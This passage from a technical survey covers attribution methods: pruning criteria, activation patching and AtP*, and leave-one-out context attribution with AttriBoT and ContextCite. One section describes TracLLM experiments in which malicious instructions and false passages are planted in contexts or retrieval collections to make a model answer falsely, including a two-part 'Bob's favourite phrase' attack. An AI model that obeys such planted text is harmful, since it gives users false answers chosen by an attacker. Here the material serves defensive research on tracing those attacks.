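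In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla used second derivatives to decide which individual weights to delete. Training pushes the first derivatives of the error towards zero, so after training they are a poor guide to the effect of deleting a weight. The score for a weight $w_k$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}H_{kk}w_k^2$, where $H_{kk}$ is the second derivative of the error with respect to that weight. A weight of 2 with a second derivative of 3 scores 6, while a weight of 0.5 with a second derivative of 100 scores 12.5. Deleting the smallest weights first, a common rule at the time, would remove the second weight before the first, even though the first has the lower score.

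The score leaves out second-order terms that involve two different weights. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1993) describes this as an assumption made to simplify computation. Like the joint effects of sources in a prompt, these terms matter only when the user deletes several weights together.

### An exhaustive comparison on 4,224 feature maps

In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016), Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues compared several low-compute criteria with the real effect of deletion. They used VGG-16, an image classifier with 4,224 feature maps, each a grid of numbers that records how strongly one pattern appears at each place in the picture. After training the network further to recognize 200 species of bird, they deleted each map in turn and recorded the change in the loss (the training error). With nearly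 6,000 training images, this took about 25 million forward passes. They call the resulting ranking the oracle.

For each image, their own criterion multiplies each number in a map by its derivative, averages the products over the map, and takes the absolute value. It then averages these values over the images. Taking the absolute value before averaging over the images keeps increases and decreases in the loss from cancelling out. If deleting a map would raise the loss by 0.3 on one image and lower it by 0.3 on another, the average change is 0, but the average absolute change is 0.3. The criterion therefore stays informative after training has pushed the average derivative towards zero.

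It also estimates something slightly different from the oracle, which takes the absolute change in the loss over the whole dataset and would give this map a score of 0. The table shows Spearman's rho between four criteria and the oracle, before and after rescaling. Rescaling divides each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in the same layer. The ImageNet columns are for AlexNet, an older classifier, on a large general collection of photographs.

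| Criterion | VGG-16, birds | VGG-16, birds, rescaled | AlexNet, ImageNet | AlexNet, ImageNet, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Mean activation | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.72 | – |
| Derivative times activation | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

The correlation probably rises from 0.14 to 0.73 because rescaling within each layer cancels the effect of map size. The first-order estimate for deleting a whole map is the sum of the products over the map, but the criterion uses their average. Maps in VGG-16's first layers have 224 × 224 = 50,176 positions and those in its last convolutional layers have 14 × 14 = 196, so averaging shrinks the early scores 256 times more. The low raw correlation is therefore poor evidence against first-order estimates in general.

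After rescaling, the derivative-based criterion's agreement with the oracle's ranking was between 0.70 and 0.78 for all four network-dataset pairs involving birds or flowers. On ImageNet, it did worse than Optimal Brain Damage and even worse than the unscaled size of the weights, which takes almost no computation. Agreement also varied across the layers of VGG-16, from 0.95 in the first to 0.54 in the eighth. These estimates are useful approximations of the oracle's ranking, but not close enough to replace it.

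The reference itself seems to be stable. A later study, *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019), reports a 95.67% correlation between oracles calculated from training data and from test data. The methods ranked in the same order with either oracle.

Even stable scores for single deletions can be a poor guide to deleting many parts. Molchanov and colleagues removed maps from VGG-16 one after another in the oracle's order, without recalculating the order or retraining. Ranking by the absolute change in the loss preserved accuracy better than ranking by the signed change, although the signed ranking starts with the maps whose individual removal lowers the loss. They suggest that the large changes accumulate and make the network unstable. *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2024) makes the point more generally with an example in which the best single unit to delete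 is number 5 but the best pair is 2 and 7, so no ranking can produce both choices.

The accuracy of the final pruned network is a weaker test of a ranking than correlation with the oracle, because pruning usually alternates with retraining, which can evidently repair much of the damage from a poor choice. With 100 training updates between deletions on ImageNet, the derivative-based criterion was only 1% to 10% more accurate than random deletion for the same number of deleted maps. With 1,000 updates, both methods did significantly better.

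### Activation patching

Researchers often want to know which parts of a language model produce a particular answer. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts and copy one part's activation (the number or vector it computes) from one run into the other. In *AtP*, for example, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use the prompts "City: Barcelona, Country:" and "City: Beijing, Country:". They run the model on the Barcelona prompt, replace a neuron's activation with its value from the Beijing run, and record how much the log-probability of "Spain" changes.

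Activation patching is related to LOO, but it replaces a part's activation with one from another input instead of removing the part. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on the Barcelona prompt and 3 on the Beijing prompt, and the output measure changes by 2 for each unit of activation. Patching changes the output by 2, while setting the neuron to zero changes it by 8. If the activation is 4 on both prompts, patching has no effect, even if the model could not answer without that neuron. Patching therefore finds parts that distinguish Spain from China but misses parts the model needs for both prompts, such as those that recognize a question about countries.

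The direction of copying also affects what is tested. Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, a post based on work at the AI company Anthropic, copies activations from the intact prompt into the altered one, which tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the answer. Kramár and colleagues copy in the opposite direction, which tests whether the part is necessary and is closer to LOO.

Either way, each part requires its own forward pass. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching (AtP) reduces this to two forward passes and one backward pass for all of them. If $n$ is the activation of one part and $\mathcal{L}$ is the output measure, the estimated effect of replacing $n_{\text{clean}}$ with $n_{\text{other}}$ is

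$$(n_{\text{other}} - n_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n},$$

with the derivative taken at $n_{\text{clean}}$. This is the first-order deletion estimate with the other prompt's activation as the baseline. Counting a backward pass as two forward passes, Nanda calculates a speedup of about 30,000 for patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. He found the approximation decent for small parts such as the outputs of single heads and bad for large ones such as the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its result.

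### Why attribution patching misses important parts

Kramár and colleagues were mainly concerned with false negatives, which are parts with a large true effect but a small estimated one. A user can detect a false positive by patching that part directly, but finding a false negative may require patching every part. They identified two common causes of false negatives.

One is saturated attention. The attention weight from one position to another depends on the product of the first position's query vector and the second position's key vector. If only that key changes, the weight is a sigmoid function of the product, so the gradient can greatly underestimate the effect of a patch, as in the earlier sigmoid example.

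The remedy, called the QK fix, is to recalculate the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Recalculating the weights separately for every key would take computation that grows with the cube of the prompt's length. But changing one key leaves the other positions' weights in the same proportions to one another, so a single scaling factor per query describes how they change. With this shortcut, the fix for all keys and queries together takes less computation than two forward passes.

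The other cause is cancellation, because a part's direct effect on the output can be offset by its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, so the true effect is 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is $5 - 4.95 = 0.05$, a tenth of the true effect.

To reduce this problem, Kramár and colleagues recalculate the estimate once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero. They then add up the absolute values and divide by the number of layers minus one. In the example, suppose the network has 36 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking the gradient through that layer gives an estimate of 5, blocking it through the part's own layer gives 0, and blocking it through any of the other 34 gives 0.05. The result is $6.7/35 \approx 0.19$, which is still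 too small but moves the part well up the ranking. They call this step GradDrop, and they call AtP with both corrections AtP\*.

The evidence that cancellation causes these errors is suggestive but incomplete. For three neurons that GradDrop moved up most clearly, the direct effect was 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times the total effect. In the first two, indirect effects cancelled most of the direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

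### How much computation the estimates save

The experiments used Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The largest has 36 layers of 20,480 neurons each. On the city prompts, four token positions can differ between the two runs, which gives about 2.9 million combinations of neuron and position.

| Calculation for the 36-layer model | Approximate computation, in forward passes |
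|---|---|
| Patching each neuron at each of the four positions | 2.9 million |
| AtP | 4 |
| QK fix, for attention keys and queries | less than 2 more |
| GradDrop | 72 more, or 37 if the program reuses intermediate results |

These figures cover only the estimates, but Kramár and colleagues also count the passes needed to check them. They go down the estimated ranking, patching one part at a time, until they have found the $K$ parts with the largest true effects. A perfect ranking would need $K$ checks. If the three parts with the largest true effects had estimated ranks of 1, 2 and 5,000, finding them all would take 5,000 checks, so one false negative can account for nearly all the checks.

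By this measure, AtP needed much less computation than patching parts in random order or in groups, and AtP\* improved significantly on AtP. For attention on the city prompts, most of the gain came from the QK fix. GradDrop helped with some of the worst-ranked neurons, but its initial computation is wasted when it finds nothing new. Requiring only 90% of the top parts to be found showed that AtP\* had missed only a small minority. AtP and AtP\* were only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated texts, where the substituted activations have no clear connection to the answer.

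AtP still did well on sets of 100 or 120 prompt pairs, but GradDrop added less, because cancellation on one pair often does not occur on another. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend AtP\* for single pairs. For larger sets, they recommend the QK fix alone for attention and plain AtP for neurons. On one set of prompts, AtP\* was notably worse at estimating patches in the direction that Nanda used, and they have no satisfactory explanation.

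They also propose a test for false negatives among the parts that AtP\* ranks low. They patch random subsets of those parts and compare the average effect of the subsets that include a given part with the average effect of those that don't. If the averages are close, the part probably has little effect. The test gives an upper limit on the largest effect missed, at a chosen confidence level, but it assumes that effects roughly add. Interactions between parts bias the comparison, so they kept the subsets small by giving each part a 1% or 3% chance of being included.

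These tests measure how well AtP finds the most important parts, but Kramár and colleagues present no evidence on how closely its estimates match the sizes of the true effects. They used few prompts because measuring the true effects takes so many passes. The true effects also share a limitation with LOO. If later parts of the network compensate when an earlier one changes, patching the earlier part has little effect, even though it normally contributes to the answer.

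Kramár and colleagues expect gradient estimates to work best for small, numerous parts such as neurons and attention heads. They are less sure about whole layers, because larger changes may have less linear effects. Removing a sentence from a prompt is also a large change, since it affects every later position in every layer, so success with neurons is only weak evidence that a single gradient can estimate a sentence's leave-one-out score.

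## Experiments on large language models' contexts

Gradients and attention weights take little computation, but neither has a strong record of predicting the effect of removing a whole sentence from a prompt. Liu and colleagues developed AttriBoT, which removes text and reruns a model, as exact leave-one-out (LOO) does, but saves computation by removing larger pieces first, running a smaller model, or both. They checked its results against the exact LOO scores of models with about 70 billion parameters.

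### Removing paragraphs before sentences

Suppose a context has ten paragraphs of four sentences each, and the user wants a score for every sentence. Hierarchical attribution has four steps:

1. Remove each paragraph in turn and record how far the log-probability of the response falls. This is a leave-k-out score, the change in the output measure when $k$ features go together (here $k = 4$).
2. Keep a fraction $\beta$ of the paragraphs, those with the highest scores. With $\beta = 0.2$, two paragraphs remain.
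3. Join these paragraphs into a shorter context.
4. Remove each sentence of the shorter context in turn and calculate its LOO score there.

With $n$ sources in groups of $H$, the paragraph stage takes $n/H$ passes over $n-H$ sources each, and the sentence stage takes $\beta n$ passes over $\beta n - 1$ sources each. Exact LOO takes $n$ passes over $n-1$ sources, so the speedup is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{\frac{n}{H}(n-H) + \beta n(\beta n-1)} = \frac{n-1}{\left(\beta^2+\frac{1}{H}\right)n-\beta-1}.$$

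In the example, exact LOO processes 40 × 39 = 1,560 sentences, and the hierarchical method processes 10 × 36 + 8 × 7 = 416, which makes it 3.75 times faster. If the context grows but the method keeps the same number of paragraphs, the speedup approaches $H$.

Larger groups don't always save more, because they leave more sentences for the second stage. With 1,000 sentences and two groups kept, groups of 10 give a speedup of 10, groups of 50 give 35, and groups of 100 give only 20.

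The method assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' LOO scores. Liu and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA and found a Pearson correlation of 0.97 between the two. Even when scores are additive, the method can discard important sentences. If a paragraph has one sentence that scores 3.0 and another that scores −2.9, the paragraph scores only 0.1, so the method discards both.

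Shortening the context can also change the scores of the sentences that remain. Suppose two paragraphs each have a sentence giving the museum's opening year, so both sentences have exact LOO scores near zero. If the method keeps only one of the paragraphs, the sentence in it gets a high score. That score is an error by the standard of exact LOO, though many users would prefer it. Liu and colleagues strongly recommend deleting duplicated information before calculating LOO scores or any approximation of them.

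### Letting a smaller model do the removals

A proxy model is a smaller model whose LOO scores are used in place of the target model's. The target model generates the response $R$, and the proxy assigns a probability to $R$, first with the full context and then with each source removed in turn. The proxy's probability for $R$ only has to rise and fall under the same conditions as the target's, even if the proxy would not have generated $R$ itself.

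If the target has $P$ parameters and the proxy has $P'$, the speedup is $P/P'$, which is 8.75 for an 8-billion-parameter (8B) proxy of a 70B model and 70 for a 1B proxy. Using a proxy assumes that models of one family, with the same architecture and training data but different sizes, have similar LOO scores. On the sentences of HotpotQA, the Pearson correlation with the 70B model's scores was 0.94 for the 8B proxy and 0.88 for the 1B proxy. A few very large scores can dominate a Pearson correlation, so these results are better evidence that the proxies find the most important sentences than that they rank the rest correctly.

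In proxy pruning, the proxy scores all the sources, the program keeps the fraction $\alpha$ with the highest scores, and the target model calculates LOO scores on the shortened context. The last step corrects the proxy's errors among the remaining sources, but it can't recover an important source that the proxy ranked too low. On HotpotQA, the 8B proxy's ten highest-ranked sentences included 85% of the sources with outlying scores in the 70B model. Keeping half of the sources raises this figure only to about 90%, so the proxy makes some large ranking errors.

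The table applies the formulas to the context of 40 sentences, with a 70B target.

| Method | Speedup over exact LOO | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value caching | 2 | none | 2 |
| Hierarchical | $\frac{n-1}{(\beta^2+1/H)n-\beta-1}$ | $H=4$, $\beta=0.2$ | 3.75 |
| Proxy | $\frac{P}{P'}$ | 8B proxy | 8.75 |
| Proxy | $\frac{P}{P'}$ | 1B proxy | 70 |
| Proxy pruning | $\frac{P(n-1)}{(\alpha^2P+P')n-\alpha P-P'}$ | 8B proxy, $\alpha=0.25$ | 5.8 |
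| Proxy pruning | $\frac{P(n-1)}{(\alpha^2P+P')n-\alpha P-P'}$ | 1B proxy, $\alpha=0.25$ | 13.9 |

With a 1B proxy, pruning is far slower than using the proxy alone, because the target model's work on the last ten sentences takes 80% of the total time. The speedup approaches $P/P'$ only when the context is long and pruning keeps a fixed number of sources.

Together, caching, starting with paragraphs and using a 1B proxy throughout reduce the example's computation by a factor of about 430 compared with exact LOO on the target without caching. This figure includes the proxy's first pass over the context, which the formulas leave out.

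### The test against exact scores

Liu and colleagues used two target models released in 2024, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The proxies for Llama had 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and those for Qwen ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion. All the models were trained to follow instructions. The task was to answer a question from a supplied text, using three datasets of different lengths.

| Dataset | Text | Source | Sources per example | Groups per example | Tokens per example |
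|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | paragraphs from several Wikipedia pages | sentence | 41.2 | 9.9 | 1,249 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | one Wikipedia article | sentence | 50.1 | 10.0 | 1,592 |
| QASPER | one paper on language processing | paragraph | 38.2 | 12.7 | 4,116 |

The AttriBoT paper measured how well each method found the outliers among the target model's exact leave-one-out (LOO) scores, using mean average precision (mAP), and plotted the results against GPU time. The faster methods it compared with AttriBoT were attention weights summed over all layers and heads, the gradient size for each source, ContextCite, and the similarity between each source and the response according to a small text-embedding model.

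The gradient baseline used only the size of the gradient, not the first-order estimate of a leave-one-out score, so its results are weak evidence about how well a gradient could estimate the effect of removing a sentence.

Liu and colleagues chose examples short enough for exact LOO. They cut each SQuAD article to its first ten paragraphs, discarded questions whose answer came later, and kept only QASPER papers with fewer than 60 paragraphs. Any comparison with exact scores needs a similar limit. But saving computation matters most for contexts of 100,000 tokens or more, where there is more irrelevant text that a proxy could wrongly rank above the relevant passage.

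### Speed and agreement

On all three datasets with Llama as the target, AttriBoT was Pareto-optimal, meaning that no baseline agreed better with the exact scores for the same GPU time. Its fastest settings were more than 300 times faster than exact LOO and still agreed with the target better than earlier low-compute methods did. They also took about a thirtieth of the GPU time needed to generate the response, or about 0.6 GPU-seconds for HotpotQA, where a response took 18 GPU-seconds on average.

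Agreement fell as the proxy became smaller, and it also depended on how many paragraphs or sentences the program kept. Caching, as expected, did not reduce agreement. In practice it made the calculation 1.6 times faster, compared with a theoretical factor of 2.

Liu and colleagues advise users to always cache, then try hierarchical removal and pruning, and switch to smaller models only if they need more speed. They consider three to five paragraphs or sentences generally enough to keep when little of the context is relevant. That seems optimistic for sentences. On HotpotQA, keeping ten sentences chosen by the 8B proxy missed 15% of the outliers, and keeping five would miss at least as many.

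With Qwen as the target, the results were nearly the same, except that summed attention weights did surprisingly well. Their mAP was about 10 points higher than with Llama 70B, and AttriBoT no longer beat them at every speed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found a similar difference between models when they tested attention by removing the sources it ranked highest. Attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. Evidently, a good result for attention on one model doesn't reliably predict a good result on another.

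To test how much the proxy's family matters, Liu and colleagues also paired each target with models from other developers. They used Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B as proxies for Llama 70B, and Mistral 7B and Llama 8B for Qwen 72B. The shortcuts still worked, but agreement was somewhat lower. Different training data may be part of the reason. If a fact was in the target's training data but not the proxy's, the sentence that states it will affect the proxy's output more. Users whose target has no smaller model in its family can still use a proxy from another family, but its errors are harder to predict.

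### Agreement with human-marked evidence

HotpotQA includes human annotations of the sentences that support each answer, so Liu and colleagues could also evaluate the rankings without using LOO as the reference. Against these annotations, AttriBoT's mAP was 10% lower than exact LOO's, with a 300-fold speedup. They conclude that the approximations match the human annotations more closely than they match the target model's own scores.

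However, the two losses are measured from different starting scores. Exact LOO has an mAP of 1 against itself, so any approximation must score lower. Its agreement with the annotators is already imperfect, so an approximation can rank sources they never marked differently from exact LOO without scoring any lower. The result is encouraging for using small proxies to show readers the evidence for an answer. It helps little in explaining why a particular 70B model gave a wrong answer, because the annotators marked what supports the correct one.

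### ContextCite's random removals

ContextCite removes many sources at once. Cohen-Wang and colleagues wanted to predict how a response's probability changes when any set of sources is missing, and they fit a surrogate model, a simple formula that imitates the language model under random removals. The procedure is as follows:

1. Keep or remove each source independently, with an even chance of each.
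2. Run the language model on what remains and record the probability $p$ of the original response.
3. Convert $p$ to log-odds, $y = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat this $m$ times. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used between 32 and 256 removals.
5. Fit a linear formula to the results and use each source's weight as its score.

The fitting method is LASSO, which chooses the weights $w$ and a constant $b$ to minimize

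$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(y_j - b - w\cdot v_j\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_i |w_i|.$$

Here $v_j$ is a list of ones and zeros that shows which sources were present in run $j$. The second term penalizes large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero, so the surrogate is sparse. If only $k$ of $n$ sources matter, the number of runs needed grows like $k\log n$. Going from 100 sources to 10,000 then roughly doubles the number of runs, while LOO needs 100 times as many.

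To check that each statement a model generates depends on only a few sentences in its context, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the sentences one at a time and counted those whose removal changed the statement's probability by at least a factor of two. For 95% of statements, the count was at most 11 when the model summarized news articles and at most 6 when it answered questions about Wikipedia articles. This count is itself a leave-one-out test, so it misses sentences whose facts also appear elsewhere in the context.

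The linear surrogate usually predicted the results of removals well. Over 16 randomly chosen news summaries, with 256 removals each, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual results ranged from 0.75 to 0.99. Over 16 question-answering examples, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.96, and the lowest value came from an example in which removals hardly changed the response's probability.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared their method, ContextCite, with several baselines, including LOO. Using only 32 removals, ContextCite matched or outperformed all of them, both in how much the log-probability fell when its top-ranked sources were removed and in how well it predicted the effect of removing random sources.

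ContextCite saves more computation relative to leave-one-out (LOO) when the context is longer. A random removal leaves about half of the text, so each run takes about half the computation of a LOO run. For the HotpotQA examples, which average 42 sentences, 32 random removals take about 40% of the computation of exact LOO, but 256 take three times as much as exact LOO. For TyDi QA, another question-answering dataset, which averages 166 sentences, 32 removals take a tenth of the computation of exact LOO. All of Liu and colleagues' examples were short, which helps to explain why AttriBoT could match ContextCite's agreement with LOO in far less GPU time.

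ContextCite can score separate statements within a response, using the same runs for all of them. It can miss a source because it calculates the probability of each statement given the earlier part of the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second statement follows from the first, so removing the sentence with the birth year from the context may hardly change the second statement's probability. LOO has the same problem when the response stays fixed, and a user who scores only the second statement could wrongly conclude that it didn't depend on the context.

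### When the two methods answer different questions

Liu and colleagues describe ContextCite's surrogate as an approximation of LOO scores. But even a perfectly fitted surrogate can differ from LOO, as the case where either of two sources suffices shows. The output measure is 0 when both are absent and 5 otherwise. The four possible subsets are equally likely, so the weight of A before shrinkage is the average output with A minus the average output without it:

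$$w_A = \frac{5+5}{2} - \frac{5+0}{2} = 2.5.$$

The weight of B is also 2.5, while both LOO scores are 0. LASSO's penalty reduces the weights slightly, to 2.46 at the setting that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ($\lambda = 0.01$). Neither result is wrong, because LOO measures the effect of removing A while B is present, and ContextCite measures the average effect of removing A when B is present half the time.

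The general formula for the weight before shrinkage, with all subsets equally likely, is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right],$$

which game theorists call the Banzhaf value. The LOO score is one of the $2^{n-1}$ differences in this average. For 41 sentences, it is one in about a trillion. When effects add, all the differences are equal and the two methods agree. When they don't, a low mAP for ContextCite against LOO may reflect the difference between the questions, a poor fit from too few runs, or both, and the mAP alone can't separate them.

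The choice of log-odds is another source of disagreement. A sentence that raises the probability of a response from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 2.40 to the log-odds but only 0.10 to the log-probability, which Liu and colleagues measure. For unlikely responses, the two scales are almost the same.

More copies of a fact lower ContextCite's scores too. If any one of $m$ copies produces the full effect of 5, removing a copy makes a difference only when the other $m-1$ have already been removed.

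| Copies of the fact | LOO | ContextCite, before shrinkage | Shapley value | Effect of adding one copy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.31 | 1 | 5 |

With five copies of a fact and 32 random removals, there is a 36% chance that every run keeps at least one copy, which leaves no evidence in the surrogate's training data that the fact matters. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear assumption to fail when many sources contain the same information, and they suggest holding back a few removals to check the surrogate's predictions.

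### TracLLM and planted instructions

Wang and colleagues tested several of these methods on contexts with repeated information. They wanted to find text that an attacker had planted to make a model give a false answer. In one experiment, they inserted the same malicious instruction at five random places in documents of about 11,000 words, divided the documents into 100-word passages, and used each method to pick the five passages most responsible for the answer. In another, they added five false passages to the collection from which a system retrieves 50 texts for each question.

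TracLLM divides the context into groups, scores each group, keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits those in half, and repeats until each group is a single passage. This resembles AttriBoT's hierarchical removal, but TracLLM has more than two levels and can score the groups with any attribution method, including LOO.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset of each kind. Precision is the share of the five chosen passages that were malicious.

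| Method | Planted instructions (MuSiQue): precision | Seconds | False passages (Natural Questions): precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | 0.17 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.68 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| ContextCite, 500 removals | 0.72 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |

LOO did better than random choice, which would have a precision of about 0.05 on the planted instructions, but far worse than the other removal methods. Wang and colleagues attribute LOO's poor result to the copies, and the scores for five copies in the previous table support this explanation. Those scores also fit the near-perfect result of scoring each passage alone, which took only 4 seconds because each run processed 100 words.

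ContextCite's performance depends heavily on repetition. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted one instruction per context, again with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ContextCite ranked that instruction first in 90 of 91 successful attacks. The attacks differed in other ways, but a fall to 0.72 with five copies is what we would expect from the formula.

The low precision of the sampled Shapley values in the table seems to come mainly from sampling, whereas LOO's low precision would remain with any amount of computation. Wang and colleagues estimated the Shapley values from five random orders of the passages, to match TracLLM's running time. The first copy in each order gets all the credit, so a given copy has a $(4/5)^5$, or 33%, chance of getting none in any of the five. About 67% of the copies should therefore get credit, which is close to the measured precision of 0.68. With 20 orders,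 the expected share is 99%. Wang and colleagues measured a precision of 0.95, but the calculation took 1,876 seconds per context.

Five sufficient copies are close to the worst case for LOO. It works best when the answer requires several texts together, and Wang and colleagues tried such an attack on GPT-4o-mini. One planted text gave Bob's favourite phrase, and another told the model to output Bob's favourite phrase. Scoring each passage alone found only 14% of the malicious passages, compared with 95% for TracLLM. They report no figure for LOO, which should have done well, since removing either text would break the attack. The main comparison therefore shows that LOO is unsuitable for finding repeated attacks, but not that it is poor at investigating attacks in general.

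Wang and colleagues also treat LOO as a useful component. By default, TracLLM runs its search three times, scoring groups by LOO, by Shapley values and by using each group alone, and gives every passage the highest of its three scores. It doubles the LOO scores before comparing them because they are on a different scale from the others. Each scoring method worked well in some settings, but none was best in all of them. The combination matched or beat the best single method across the settings they tried.

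Removing the five passages TracLLM had chosen and running the model again provided a check that does not depend on any ranking. With three copies of the instruction planted in each MuSiQue document, this reduced the share of successful attacks from 77% to 3%. Removing passages together shows whether the attack would still work without them, which removing them one at a time cannot show because other copies remain.

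### Choosing removals and learning from them

ContextCite chooses which segments to remove at random, without using earlier results. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* treats the choice as a bandit problem, in which a player uses past results to decide which of several slot machines with unknown payouts to try next. In a context, the method aims to use more runs to test segments that look important or whose importance is still uncertain. It did better than ContextCite in the three-segment removal test, which supports using it to find influential groups of segments, but that test does not measure agreement with LOO.

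Attention weights could become more reliable if a program learned how to combine them. Summing over all heads treats them as equally important even though they do different things, which may be why the baseline works on one model and fails on another. In 2025, Cohen-Wang and co-authors proposed using the effects of removals to learn how much each head should count. Most of the computation then goes into training, and a new context needs few or no removals of its own. The scores would still depend on which removals are used for training. Heads weighted to predict single removals would approximate LOO and give duplicated sources scores near zero, while heads weighted to predict random removals would give them scores closer to ContextCite's 2.5.

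## Experiments on how a feature is removed

To calculate exact leave-one-out (LOO) scores, Liu and colleagues deleted sentences and joined the remaining text. Abnar and Zuidema replaced each word with an unknown-word token, and Liaw and colleagues masked tokens inside the model while the other tokens kept their positions. All three procedures measure the output without the feature, but they can give different scores. An attribution method that needs less computation may therefore agree well with one version of LOO and poorly with another.

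A classifier might give the film review "It's a masterpiece." a 0.98 probability of being positive. The table compares four ways of removing "masterpiece", using invented probabilities.

| Procedure | What the classifier receives | Probability of "positive" | Score of "masterpiece" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the word and close the gap | "It's a." | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Mask the word and keep the positions | "It's a", a position that no other position can read, and the full stop | 0.40 | 0.58 |
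| Substitute a neutral value | "It's a", a token for unknown words, and the full stop | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Average over plausible replacements | "It's a classic.", "It's a film." and "It's a failure." | 0.67 | 0.31 |

For the last row, suppose a language model assigns "classic", "film" and "failure" probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% in that position, and the classifier's probabilities for the three resulting sentences are 0.97, 0.60 and 0.03. The weighted average is 0.67. The classifier and the review are the same in every row, yet the highest score is more than two and a half times the lowest. A fifth way to remove a feature is to train a new model without it, which changes the model as well as the input.

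### The objection to unusual inputs

"It's a." is an out-of-distribution input, meaning it is unlike the sentences the classifier was trained on, so the classifier's answer may reflect that oddity more than the loss of "masterpiece". *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a classifier that treats every ungrammatical sentence as negative. Deleting almost any word from a positive review would then change the prediction a lot, while deleting words from a negative review would not change it. The scores would reflect how the classifier handles bad grammar, but a reader would think they showed which words carry sentiment.

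*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives a milder example from a real classifier. The classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun." a probability of 0.979 of being positive. Replacing the second comma with the padding token, which normally only fills unused space, lowered this to 0.890, but replacing it with the word "a" gave 0.977. The comma seems to matter only because padding is unusual in the middle of a sentence. Kim and colleagues explain that neural networks tend to be less confident about unusual inputs, which inflates the scores of unimportant words.

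A model's prediction can also change too little when words are removed. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. One model correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short passage. It gave the same answer when the question was just "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, 2.3 words remained of each question about a text and 1.5 words of each sentence in an inference task. People scored 32 when answering the shortened questions and 81 when answering the full ones, while the model's answers were the same by design.

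Feng and colleagues do not attribute this to LOO. In a question about where the Broncos, an American football team, practised before the Super Bowl, "Broncos" was the least important word, and the model remained confident without it. The low score correctly reflected a fault in the model. But removing one word at a time from the full question does not reveal the same fault when it appears only after several words are gone. LOO scores could also change abruptly between nearly identical inputs. In one question, removing a single unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

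An unusual input can make a score too high or too low, and the size of the error is hard to predict. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) raise the usual objection in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, which is that nobody can tell whether performance fell because information was missing or because the input looked strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this argument too weak for a fixed model. They reason that the prediction changed because the researcher replaced a feature, and that the altered input could only have been familiar to a different model trained on different data.

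Their own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, but a model's output on a kind of input it never saw in training depends heavily on its random starting weights and training settings. Suppose someone trains two classifiers to label single words as positive or negative, then scores each word by how much the probability of "positive" drops when a mask token replaces it. Neither classifier saw the mask token in training. Both give "excellent" a probability of 0.99 and "average" 0.50, but one gives the mask token 0.30 and the other 0.80. "Excellent" then scores 0.69 in the first and 0.19 in the second, and "average" scores 0.20 and −0.30. The scores differ in size and even in sign, although the two classifiers give the same probability for every real word.

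This argument seems strongest for single words. Deleting whole sentences from a language model's context probably produces fewer strange inputs, because a document with one sentence missing usually still reads normally, apart from the occasional pronoun with nothing to refer to.

### Averaging over plausible replacements

Kim and colleagues and Harbecke and Alt independently proposed the fourth procedure in the table. Both use BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. If $x_{-i}$ is the sentence without word $i$, they estimate the classifier's output without the word as

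$$f(x_{-i}) \approx \sum_w p(w \mid x_{-i})\, f(x_{-i}, w),$$

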